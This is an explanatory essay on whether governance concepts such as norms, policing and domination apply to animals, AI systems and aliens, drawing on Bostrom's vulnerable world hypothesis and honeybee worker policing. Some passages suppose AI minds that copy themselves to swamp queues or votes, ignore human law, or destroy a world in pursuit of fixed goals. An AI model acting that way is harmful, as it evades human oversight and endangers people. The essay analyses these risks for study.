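# Do governance and coordination apply to radically non-human intelligences?

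## What does it mean to ask whether governance applies to a non-human mind?

People developed the words "governance", "law" and "policing" for their dealings with one another. Biologists have since applied some of them to ants, bees and even rings of DNA inside bacteria. Engineers apply them to groups of AI programs, and a few philosophers and lawyers apply them to superintelligent machines and civilisations on other planets. Even accounts of human politics can depend on assumptions about the agents involved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, uses "semi-anarchic default condition" to describe a world with weak policing, weak global governance and a recognisably human range of motives. How far these words can apply beyond humans depends on what they mean when applied to humans.

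### The basic vocabulary

Governance is any arrangement that shapes how several agents act so that they avoid or settle conflicts and reach joint results. The residents of an apartment block govern themselves without the state when they elect a committee, agree on quiet hours and split the cost of the roof. Coordination means that agents choose actions that fit together, with or without a central authority. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to the left, though keeping to the right would work just as well if everyone did it.

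An institution is a lasting pattern of rules or mutually expected behaviour that structures interaction. A university is one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* also lists governments, families and languages. Theories differ on what holds an institution together. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* says that social animals other than humans "do not seem to have institutions". A norm is a standard of behaviour that several agents expect of one another and uphold by mutual restraint or sanction. Queuing at a bus stop is a common example. On one view described in the same encyclopedia's *Social Norms*, a norm lasts because people prefer to conform if others do, and believe that others will.

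Enforcement is action that reduces selfish behaviour within a cooperative group, as when flatmates stop cooking for the one who never washes up. In a stricter sense, it means upholding a rule, as when a library fines someone for a late book. Policing is enforcement by members or agents of a group against other members. It can work by prevention (a patrol outside a football ground) or by sanction (a speeding ticket). Domination is a stronger party's ability to impose its will on a weaker one with little loss to itself and no check from the weaker party. A school bully who takes smaller children's lunch money dominates them.

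Norms and domination can look identical from outside. Children who hand their money to a bully every morning behave as regularly as passengers who line up for a bus, but what sustains the behavior differs. A passenger who pushes in meets protests from people about as strong as he is, whereas the bully could demand twice as much tomorrow and nobody could stop him. Researchers who study animals face the same ambiguity. In many primate groups, subordinates do not take food from dominants. According to the review *The emergence of human prosociality*, this is not a norm, because individual learning and fear of retaliation suffice to explain it.

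Policing is a borderline case of governance. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, point out that enforcers with the power to punish cheats may also have the power to take resources from their clients and give nothing back. In their model, a reputation system solves this problem because enforcers keep track of one another and sanction any who fail to punish. A police force therefore differs from a protection racket in having someone strong enough to keep the enforcers in check.

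### Two readings of the same words

On the functional reading, a concept applies wherever something plays the right causal role, whether or not anyone understands a rule. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) takes this approach to social norms, separating the regularity in a group's behaviour from the psychology that produces it. Researchers disagree about the psychology behind human norms (candidates range from explicit statements of rules to simple reinforcement learning), so a definition that requires "human norm psychology" cannot be used to determine which animals have norms. The paper instead defines the regularity as "socially maintained patterns of behavioural conformity within a community". Some social incentive, such as a punishment or a gain in status, must maintain the pattern. A crowd drinking water on a hot day does not qualify, since heat and thirst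 explain the behaviour.

The definition includes even Mormon crickets, which march in swarms, strip the ground of nutrients, and eat any cricket that strays from the march. Their behavior qualifies because it is conformity under a social incentive. Andrews and colleagues accept this deliberately because they would rather start with a broad concept and narrow it later based on evidence. They add that some human norms involve hardly more thought. On a crowded escalator, for example, people who would prefer to stand keep walking because those behind bump into them if they stop.

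Biologists have also applied the functional reading to things simpler than crickets. In *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013) describe "policing" and "obedience" among plasmids, DNA molecules that live and copy themselves inside bacteria. They claim that stable restraint in copying requires both traits to evolve together. Plasmids understand nothing, and whether the claim is true depends only on the dynamics of copying.

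Such definitions depend on naming the right role. Biologists usually call an act punishment when one individual, at some loss to itself, imposes a loss on another that failed to cooperate, and many treat policing as a special case of punishment. *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems* disputes this classification, because animals that step impartially into a fight or calm the fighters do not easily fit that definition, and grouping them with punishment hides differences in strategy.

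On the normative reading, a concept applies only to agents that can grasp rules, give reasons and be answerable to others. The classic statement of this view for law comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in passages of *The Morality of Law* collected in the Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"*. Fuller argues that anyone who sets out to govern people by rules is committed to seeing them as responsible agents who can understand a rule, follow it and answer for their failures. Secret laws, retroactive laws and orders to do the impossible insult people because they disregard this capacity. Where the capacity is absent, there is no one to insult, and "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him". Fuller gives the example of a river that shifts its course and moves twenty acres from one owner's land to another's. Nobody intended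 the change or is to blame for it, so the usual standards of justice give no guidance. If the law stopped treating people as responsible, every case would be like this one. On this view, something that cannot understand rules can be controlled, as engineers control a river with embankments, but it cannot be governed by law.

Some psychologists hold a similarly strict view. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that norms have binding force and generality, and that there is no evidence of anything like them in other primates. The review cites an experiment in which chimpanzees collapsed a food table when another animal took their food. Dominant chimpanzees did not punish thefts from others, even from their own relatives. This is evidence against third-party punishment in one species and one set-up. It is weaker evidence against norms that animals might maintain in other ways, through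 tolerance or the choice of partners.

There are cases between the two readings, because grasping a rule comes in degrees. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, whose account Monsó and Moore (2023) summarise in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, divides normative life into compliance, enforcement and commentary, meaning talk about what is appropriate. In her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, compliance and enforcement together are enough for "implicit" normativity. Vervet monkeys would have implicit normativity if newcomers to a group adopted the local diet because residents rewarded it or punished alternatives, whether or not the residents had any rule in mind. "Explicit" normativity needs commentary, which requires language. Andrews and colleagues divide rule-following into five levels, from patterns arising from shared biology to rules stated in public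 language. Answerability also requires someone else who can demand a reason and do something about a bad one.

The functional and normative readings can disagree about what governs in a warehouse. Suppose a locked thermostat holds the office at 20 degrees, which ends a quarrel among the clerks about the heating. A guard dog keeps people out of the yard, and a police officer arrests a man who has climbed the fence. On the functional reading all three do some governing, because the thermostat settles a conflict and the dog and the officer enforce a boundary. On the normative reading only the officer governs, because she can name the law the man broke and must answer for the arrest if it was unlawful. If the dog bites a delivery driver, the driver sues its owner, and if the thermostat fails, the clerks call the landlord. The readings also differ on who or what can be governed. The dog keeps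 out both foxes and burglars, which is enough on the functional reading, but the normative reading excludes the fox because it cannot trespass.

The right reading depends on the question. Judging whether an arrangement will keep the peace requires the functional reading, while judging whether it is legitimate, or who is to blame when it breaks down, requires the normative one. It is a mistake to switch readings partway through an argument, for example by treating policing among plasmids as evidence that any sufficiently clever species could live under law.

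### Could anyone recognise an alien mind's aims or rules?

Both readings assume that an observer can tell what a creature is doing, and the normative reading also assumes that the observer can tell which rules the creature takes itself to follow. An observer may be unable to do this with a very strange mind. Writers who raise this doubt usually cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." Critics have often taken the remark as bad zoology. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes one who suggests that Wittgenstein should have watched some animals.

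Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, reads the remark alongside its neighbours in the manuscripts and concludes that Wittgenstein is attacking the idea that to understand someone is to see what goes on inside him, not making a point about lions or translation. Suppose a male lion that had just taken over a pride could speak, and announced that he was about to kill his predecessor's male cubs. His behaviour would be just as puzzling as if he had said nothing. In a nearby remark, Wittgenstein makes the same point about people, saying that a traveller can master a country's language and still be unable to find his feet with its inhabitants.

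Schroeder then distinguishes three things that "understanding" can mean. One can predict a creature, see its conduct as reasonable given its aims, or "follow" it, which means being able to imagine doing the same. It is possible to have one kind of understanding without the others. In a Monty Python sketch, a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever a customer says "mattress", which is predictable but makes no sense. Of the three, governance seems to need the ability to follow others least. Neighbours who find each other's jokes baffling still share a staircase under the same rules. A fence or a threat requires only prediction, and a bargain requires some grasp of the other side's aims. The one exception is a norm that relies on disapproval, which will not restrain an agent who is unmoved by what outrages everyone else. Wittgenstein's own example of an incomprehensible person is someone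 unmoved by what excites the rest of us.

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asks whether the idea of a wholly alien way of thinking makes sense. He believes that any evidence that an activity could not be interpreted in our language would equally be evidence that it was not speech, but he thinks this claim needs a proper argument. He argues that an interpreter must know much of what a speaker believes to know what the speaker's sentences mean, and must know what the sentences mean to know in any detail what the speaker believes. At the start, the interpreter knows only which sentences the speaker holds true. The interpreter therefore has to assume that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and match sentences to circumstances on that basis. For example, if a companion with good eyesight looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl", the sensible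 guess is that he uses the word differently. Davidson calls this policy charity and holds that it "is forced on us". It follows that no interpreter could ever have grounds for concluding that other speakers think in a wholly alien way.

Applied to rules, Davidson's argument poses a dilemma for the idea of utterly alien law. If interpreters can work out what the aliens count as a reason or a violation, the two sides already agree about a great deal. If they cannot, they have no ground for saying that the aliens have law. The argument is limited to what an interpreter could recognise, so readers who think there may be facts that no interpreter could reach will not accept it as proof that alien schemes do not exist. A later defence, *Talking lions and lion talk* (1989), holds that the argument needs a further premise besides charity. The argument is also limited to speakers, so it does not cover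 ants and plasmids, which hold no sentences true.

For creatures that do not speak, the most useful reply is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physics. The second is to assume that it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks whose insides they have never seen. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This works on people, most mammals and chess computers, and to some extent even on clams. Dennett claims that if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of a thing's behaviour, that thing really does have beliefs and desires.

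One objection is that everything would then qualify, even a lectern, which behaves just as it would if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett answers that we gain nothing by taking the stance toward a lectern, since we already knew what it would do. A thermostat is only a slightly better case, because its supposed belief that the room is cold could as easily be about the water in a tank, if someone wired it to one. Fewer such reinterpretations are possible for a device with more senses and more ways to act. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related test, that talk of goals is justified when no single mechanical explanation covers the same range of behaviour. An animal, for example, seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and only the goal unites them.

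Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict it. By 1981, he was insisting that the success or failure of the strategy is an objective fact, which would make aims more than a convenience for the observer. He imagines Martians who can use physics to predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

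Dennett's intentional stance preserves much of the functional reading, because an observer can test for aims without sharing them. It is less reliable with very alien minds, because the observer has to judge what a mind ought to want. Dennett's starting list of desires includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, which is a fair guess for an animal but may be a poor one for a machine or an extraterrestrial. If nobody knows what a mind is for, the observer has to infer its aims from its conduct, and many sets of aims can fit the same conduct. Having aims also does not make a mind answerable, since a chess computer has aims in Dennett's sense but cannot answer for what it does. Answerability requires something like the common ground that Davidson describes, with enough of it for the two sides to argue about a rule.

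### Five ways to differ, and a test

"Non-human" covers several kinds of distance, which vary independently.

| Dimension | What may differ | Clearest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What the agent finally wants, and whether it minds loss, pain or death | AI systems, superintelligences, extraterrestrials |
| Cognition | How the agent learns, represents the world and communicates, if it does so at all | Insects, AI systems; genomes and plasmids, which have no cognition |
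| Individuality | Where one agent stops and the next begins | Insect colonies, genomes and symbionts that share a body, minds that can be copied |
| Capability | Strength, speed and skill relative to the others | Superintelligences, much older civilisations |
| Contact | Whether agents can observe, signal to and reach one another | Civilisations many light-years apart |

Humans also differ from one another on most of these dimensions, but little enough that the ordinary concepts still apply. Other agents can be close to the human case on one dimension and far from it on another. Honeybees are very different from humans in cognition and individuality, yet the bees in a hive live in constant contact. A distant civilisation might resemble a human society in every other respect but be too far away for any police to reach. A superintelligence trained on human writing could understand every human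 law and have no reason to fear any of them.

A blanket answer is therefore unlikely to be right. For each concept, we need to ask what it does, what agents must be like for it to do that, and whether the agents in question qualify. The bus queue, for example, settles who boards first without a fight. For that to work, passengers must be able to notice who came before them, care if others protest, and take up one place each. Software agents waiting for time on a shared computer might meet all of these conditions until one of them makes a thousand copies of itself and puts every copy in line. A queue needs a way to count claimants, and for humans, counting bodies works. For software agents, the operator could fix the queue by giving places to owners instead of copies.

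## How much of Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" is specific to humans?

Bostrom introduced the semi-anarchic default condition in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a warning about technology. The paper compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists could not be sure of that before they did the research.

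According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits" the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

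The condition has three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups in their territory to do illegal things, particularly things that more than 99 per cent of the population very strongly disfavours.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems and protect global commons, particularly when the stakes are high and touch vital national security interests.
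3. Diverse motivations. A large population of actors, both individuals and states, has "a wide and recognizably human distribution of motives". Many of them act largely from perceived self-interest, for example for money, power, status, comfort or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they paid heavily for it.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom also includes some anarchy "at the bottom", since even well-run states fail to prevent every murder.

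### The apocalyptic residual and the ways out

Different dangers depend on different parts of the motive clause. If a technology made it profitable for governments to strike first, or for billions of people to pollute, ordinary self-interest would be enough to cause a disaster. If a technology made mass destruction cheap and easy, the danger would come from the residual, the small fraction of people who would choose to cause it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He reasons that human character and circumstances vary so much that for any action, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen.

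Deterrence means preventing an act by making the agent expect to lose more from it than it gains. It could work on an extortionist who threatens a city for money and hopes to spend it, but not on someone who will accept prison or death to see the city destroyed. Bostrom concludes that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every culprit, so they would have to stop the act beforehand.

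Bostrom considers four routes to stability: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks stopping technology altogether would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour slowing particularly dangerous research and speeding up protective research.

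Bostrom has little more hope for changing people's preferences. If one person can end civilisation, shrinking the residual achieves nothing until it reaches zero. If devastation would take more people than that, nobody knows how many more, and he suggests treating each order of magnitude within a range of several as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual would then cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range three orders wide and 5 per cent of a range six orders wide.

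Preference change would help more where a few governments hold the dangerous capability. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Preference change would help little where the danger comes from many people being tempted to do something harmful. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it some share of annual income, but civilisation collapses if half of humanity takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took a saving of 2 per cent to tempt half of them, that would prevent only the disasters in which the saving lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

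That leaves policing and global governance, and Bostrom argues that some dangers would require both. He allows an exception for "extreme forms of worldwide re-engineering of human nature", which he does not expect. But setting preferences could be a routine part of designing an artificial mind.

### Where the definition assumes humans

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes briefly that the meanings of "governance" and "diverse motivations" might be unclear for lifeforms very different from us, but does not pursue the question. He also observes that Bostrom defines the semi-anarchic default condition mostly by what a civilisation lacks. This makes the definition easy to apply too widely. A pond of bacteria also lacks the capacity for global governance, but it would be odd to call the pond semi-anarchic, because the lack of a capacity matters only if the creatures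 have a problem that the capacity would solve.

The policing clause presupposes states with territories and laws. On the functional reading, most of this is replaceable. Any body that can watch its members and stop them would serve as the state, and "illegal" could be read as "what that body is trying to stop". Bostrom's use of "governance" is largely functional. For his hypothesis, he says, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. In the previous section's terms, that is domination, and on the normative reading it might not be government at all.

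The 99 per cent test is harder to apply to non-human minds, because it requires a population whose members can be counted. Suppose that 999 of a thousand minds abhor an act and one approves of it. The act passes the test, since 99.9 per cent are against it. If the supporter then makes 99 copies of itself, the share against falls to 999 in 1,099, or about 91 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Bostrom elsewhere adds that a large supermajority of "power-weighted" stakeholders should also condemn the act. Weighting by power would help if the copies had to share the original's power, but not if each copy added to it.

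The very effective policing Bostrom describes also depends on human bodies. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and software would classify the wearer's hand movements and surroundings. If something looked suspicious, the software would alert an officer, who could send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total. His estimate depends on each person needing only one tag and the number of people staying fairly stable. A program that could move between computers would need a quite different kind of tag.

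Some of the motives on Bostrom's list apply more widely beyond humans than others. Comfort matters only to a creature that can be uncomfortable, and status only to one that cares about its rank, while power is useful for a much wider range of goals. But the list only gives examples. The words "recognizably human" matter more to the argument, because they support the claim that a residual of destructive actors exists. We know from experience that people vary widely and that some have tried to kill as many others as they could. Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that sought nuclear and biological weapons. We have no such experience with a population of a different origin, so the claim that some of its members would be this destructive would have to be shown separately.

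### Other inhabitants for a vulnerable planet

The physical side of the hypothesis is not specific to humans. Nielsen sketches a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated in inert magnesium oxide. Fires would not ordinarily occur there, because carbon dioxide smothers them. But someone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which would burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire would spread as far as the sand did. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it works, any creature that learned enough chemistry could burn the planet, but whether one would do so depends on what the inhabitants are like.

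Suppose the inhabitants form a single colony and can leave descendants only through the same queen. (Real insect colonies are less harmonious.) No member gains by harming the rest, so there is no self-interested majority to restrain, but members could still blunder or malfunction. Guards who kept the others away from sparks would therefore be useful, and their reliability would matter. Global governance would be relevant only if there were several colonies, each with its own queen, and it would then matter as much as it does among states.

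Copies of one mind would all have the same motives, at least until experience changed some of them. They could still come into conflict if those motives were selfish. Copies of a miser would each want the money for themselves, and could ruin a common resource just as humans do. Copies that all wanted the same outcome, such as the survival of a certain forest, would have much less to quarrel about. In either population, guards would have little to do if the original mind would never set a destructive fire, but if it would, the guards might help, because they would be copies too.

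If five machines shared the planet, each built to produce as much as possible of a different thing, global governance would keep its full meaning, since the machines could fall into an arms race or fear a first strike as states do. Policing "at the bottom" would lose its meaning if none of them contained smaller agents with aims of their own. The 99 per cent test would not work, because more than 99 per cent of five is all five, so an act that even one machine favoured could never count as forbidden. (The test can override a lone dissenter only in a population of more than a hundred.) It would also be less clear what counted as a residual, since a machine that burned the planet because ash suited its goal would be pursuing its ordinary business, like a builder clearing a site. With only five agents, Bostrom's statistical argument would not show how likely such a machine was, and one would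 have to examine each of them.

The remaining case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government or a superintelligent machine could be one. Bostrom also counts a population that shares fundamentally the same values, or one in which everybody follows a moral code that favours those who follow it. All of these could solve global coordination problems, so a singleton is by definition no longer semi-anarchic at the highest level.

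A singleton may still have members to police. Bostrom stresses that it could contain an enormous variety of agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and on the magnesium planet any one of them might strike a spark. Whether a government counts as a singleton also depends on how far away other powers are. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

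### Ten million agents, or one agent ten million times

Bostrom's case for a residual needs many individuals who differ independently of one another. This is easier to see in a more abstract model from Sotos (2017), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, which reduces a civilisation to two numbers: *E*, the number of entities that could end it, and *P*, the chance per year that any given one of them does. *P* covers every reason, including greed, hatred, mental illness and faulty safety design. The chance of surviving *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Sotos applies the formula to extraterrestrials as well as humans, and would count machine intelligences in *E* if they had the means.

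For humans, Sotos used scientific authorship as a stand-in for the ability to engineer a plague, and found about 180,000 people who had published at least five articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending our civilisation, its median lifespan would be 3.8 years. Nobody has measured that chance, and publishing five articles is weak evidence that someone could make such a plague, so the result is not a forecast, but it illustrates how quickly tiny chances add up when *E* is large. The formula contains nothing specific to humans, though it does assume, as Sotos states, that the entities act independently.

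The effect of that assumption is easier to see without the years. If ten million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of having a destructive character, and their characters are independent, the chance that none is destructive is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000. This is about e^(−10), or one in 22,000, so at least one is almost certainly destructive. If the agents are instead ten million copies of one mind with the same one-in-a-million chance, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them are destructive, and otherwise none are. The expected number of destructive agents is ten in both populations.

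Intermediate cases are possible too, in which a smaller number of independently formed minds each have many copies:

| Independently formed minds | Copies of each | Chance that any agent is destructive | Average number destructive when any are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 63% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10,000,000 |

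Which population is safer depends on how many attackers it takes to cause a disaster. On the magnesium planet one is enough, so the independent agents are almost certainly doomed and the copies are almost certainly safe. If the weapon instead destroys one city at a time and it takes a hundred attackers to bring down civilisation, the independent agents are safer. They will produce about ten attackers, and the chance that they produce a hundred is less than one in 10^62, while the chance for the copies is still one in a million. The copies become the more dangerous population once a disaster requires about 29 attackers.

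The same contrast appears in a technical remark by Sotos that if entities differ in how dangerous they are, a civilisation's prospects are worse than the average danger suggests. This is correct for differences between entities, but uncertainty that they share makes the prospects better than the average suggests. If two entities each have a 10 per cent chance of ending the world, its chance of survival is 81 per cent. If one has no chance and the other has a 20 per cent chance, survival falls to 80 per cent. But if either both are harmless or both have a 20 per cent chance, and the two cases are equally likely, survival averages 82 per cent.

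These figures assume that an agent's copies all behave the same way, whatever situation they are in. But a mind might be harmless in almost every situation and destructive in a few rare ones. Ten million copies in ten million different situations would then amount to many separate trials, and at least one copy would be more likely to turn destructive than if there were only a single draw.

Agents with entirely good motives can also cause harm by acting independently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if any member of a group can take some far-reaching step alone, and each cares only about the common good but acts on personal judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best. Publishing the design of a nuclear weapon is one of Bostrom's examples, since a single scientist who misjudges the benefits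 can do it. If the agents were copies that had the same evidence and reasoned in the same way, adding more of them would not make an error more likely, but if one misjudged the matter, all would.

Copies may share weaknesses as well as mistakes. Sotos expects designed software to be less diverse than evolved organisms, which could make it comparatively easy to build something that destroys a whole civilisation of machines. A singleton has a similar drawback. Bostrom writes that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", because a bad singleton has no neighbours that could overtake it or draw away its people, as a failing state does.

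Preference modification among humans has to reach millions of people whose characters formed separately. If an intelligence is copied, correcting the original beforehand would correct every copy, but a fault introduced at that stage would spread just as widely.

### Is the danger growing, and is the residual fixed?

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that the human world is moving towards Bostrom's scenario. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time, whether by guns, germs or computer hacking. He added a comment by Anders Sandberg, who had found that the theoretical lethality of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But Sandberg also found that a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

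The best reply is that the hypothesis does not rest on a trend, because a black ball is a discovery, and the damage people could do before it may give little warning of it. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, a wartime chief of staff who said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. But as Nielsen acknowledges, a claim about all possible future technologies is not testable in the usual way, so past data can do little to support the hypothesis either. Sandberg's point about support teams is also less reassuring when the attacker is not human. A human attacker has to recruit helpers, who may refuse or go to the police, whereas a mind that can copy itself could use its copies instead.

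Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because extreme scenarios that favour more governance are hard to weigh against extreme scenarios that favour less. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of governance as well as new benefits. Bostrom does name several dangers, including despots who become impossible to overthrow and a world order with a single point of failure. But he does not weigh them against the benefits, and he says that his argument supplies one reason for stronger governance without settling whether it would be desirable overall.

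The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect* (2025) that it is a mistake to treat the residual as a fixed list of people, since social conditions produce its members, and totalitarianism produces many of them. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysics student who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so creates a need for more surveillance. He proposes deradicalisation, along with mapping future technologies so that researchers can avoid the black balls.

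A character in a novel is not evidence of the effect's size, and Ćirković does not estimate what share of the residual totalitarianism creates. He also concedes that deradicalisation may not eliminate the residual, though he thinks it would buy time. Bostrom's arithmetic about halving the residual is the strongest reply, but it also applies to increases. If halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, a surveillance state that doubled it would raise the risk by no more than that. On the same assumptions, a tenfold increase would raise the risk by somewhere between a sixth and a third.

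Ćirković's objection also weakens the assumption that people's motives are independent of one another. If one regime embitters a million people at once, their motives have a common cause, which makes a human population a little more like a population of copies. But the mechanism he describes depends on the human emotions of grief, humiliation and disillusionment. A machine with a fixed goal might feel none of these, in which case surveillance would not radicalise it and kinder treatment would not win it over.

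## How do insect societies enforce order and make joint decisions?

Honeybee workers can leave descendants without the queen, unlike the members of the imaginary colony on the magnesium planet. A worker bee cannot mate, but she has ovaries, and in bees, ants and wasps an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so she can have sons without a father. In a colony with a queen, only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, largely because workers find and eat each other's eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing.

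### Why a worker gains by eating another worker's egg

Natural selection favours behaviour that passes on copies of an animal's genes, including the copies in its relatives. Whether egg-eating does this depends on the chance that a random gene in a worker is also present, through common descent, in each male the colony might rear. Females have two sets of genes, one from each parent, while males have a single set from their mother.

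A worker's son has a 1/2 chance of carrying a copy of any given gene of hers, since each of her eggs receives half her genes. Her brother, a son of the queen, has a 1/4 chance, because there is a 1/2 chance that the worker got the gene from the queen and a 1/2 chance that the queen passed the same copy to him.

A worker's relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with, because the two workers may have different fathers. Suppose the queen mated with *k* unrelated males who share paternity equally. If a gene in the first worker came from the queen (probability 1/2), the other worker also has it with probability 1/2. If it came from the father (probability 1/2), the other worker has it only if she has the same father, which has probability 1/*k*. A shared father always passes the gene to both, because he has only one set of genes. Adding the two routes gives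 a relatedness between workers of 1/4 + 1/(2*k*). The other worker passes the gene to her son with probability 1/2, so the first worker's relatedness to him is 1/8 + 1/(4*k*).

If a worker eats another worker's egg and the colony rears one of the queen's sons instead, she gains a brother in place of a nephew. Considering only relatedness, this benefits her genetically when her relatedness to the nephew, 1/8 + 1/(4*k*), is less than her relatedness to the brother, 1/4. This is true when *k*, the queen's effective number of mates, is greater than 2.

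| Queen's mates (*k*) | Own son | Another worker's son | Queen's son | Does policing pay on relatedness alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Makes no difference |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |

A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to any other male, however often the queen mates. When the queen has mated with more than two males (*k* > 2), a worker stands to gain both by laying her own eggs and by eating other workers' eggs.

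A queen's relatedness is 1/2 to her own sons and 1/4 to her workers' sons, so she gains by eating workers' eggs whatever *k* is, and queens do this in many species with small colonies. This arrangement is closer to domination, though bumblebee workers sometimes kill their queen. In a honeybee colony of up to 50,000 workers, one queen could not check all the workers' eggs, but the workers can because the number of police grows with the number of potential cheats.

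### What the experiments found

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the idea in 1989, in *Worker policing in the honeybee*. They chose honeybees because the queens mate with 10 to 20 males, which makes policing likely according to the theory. *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides by Ratnieks, describes the procedure. The researchers took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They moved both into neighbouring cells of the size that bees use for rearing males. They then put the comb into a third colony, behind a grid that kept its queen out, and counted the eggs at intervals. Within an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs had gone, while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated in this way.

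That experiment used eggs from elsewhere, so it did not show how often workers lay in an undisturbed colony. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) studied four colonies whose queens carried a different form of an enzyme from most of their workers. A fresh egg contains its mother's form, so some of the workers' eggs could be identified. Of 413 male eggs collected within two hours of laying, eight could not have been the queen's, compared with only four of 1,549 left overnight. Visscher also put worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies and found that about 2.6 per cent of those remaining disappeared each minute, so half were gone in under half an hour. Working backwards from these results, he estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of all male eggs, though anything from 4 to 14 per cent would fit the data. If 7 per cent of male eggs yield 0.1 per cent of adult males,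 policing removes roughly 99 of every 100 worker-laid eggs.

Workers also make mistakes. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that they wrongly removed 9.6 per cent of the queen's eggs from male cells over two days of the three-day egg stage. These mistakes did little harm, because the queen refilled 85 per cent of the emptied cells within three days.

These studies establish that honeybees police, but whether relatedness explains why has been harder to settle. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argued that biologists had neglected another benefit of policing, the efficiency of the colony. Laying workers do little foraging or nursing, so stopping them could benefit the colony however many times the queen mates. Hammond and Keller compared 50 species and found no effect of relatedness on the share of males that were workers' sons. European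 hornets fit their view, since the workers police even though most queens mate only once.

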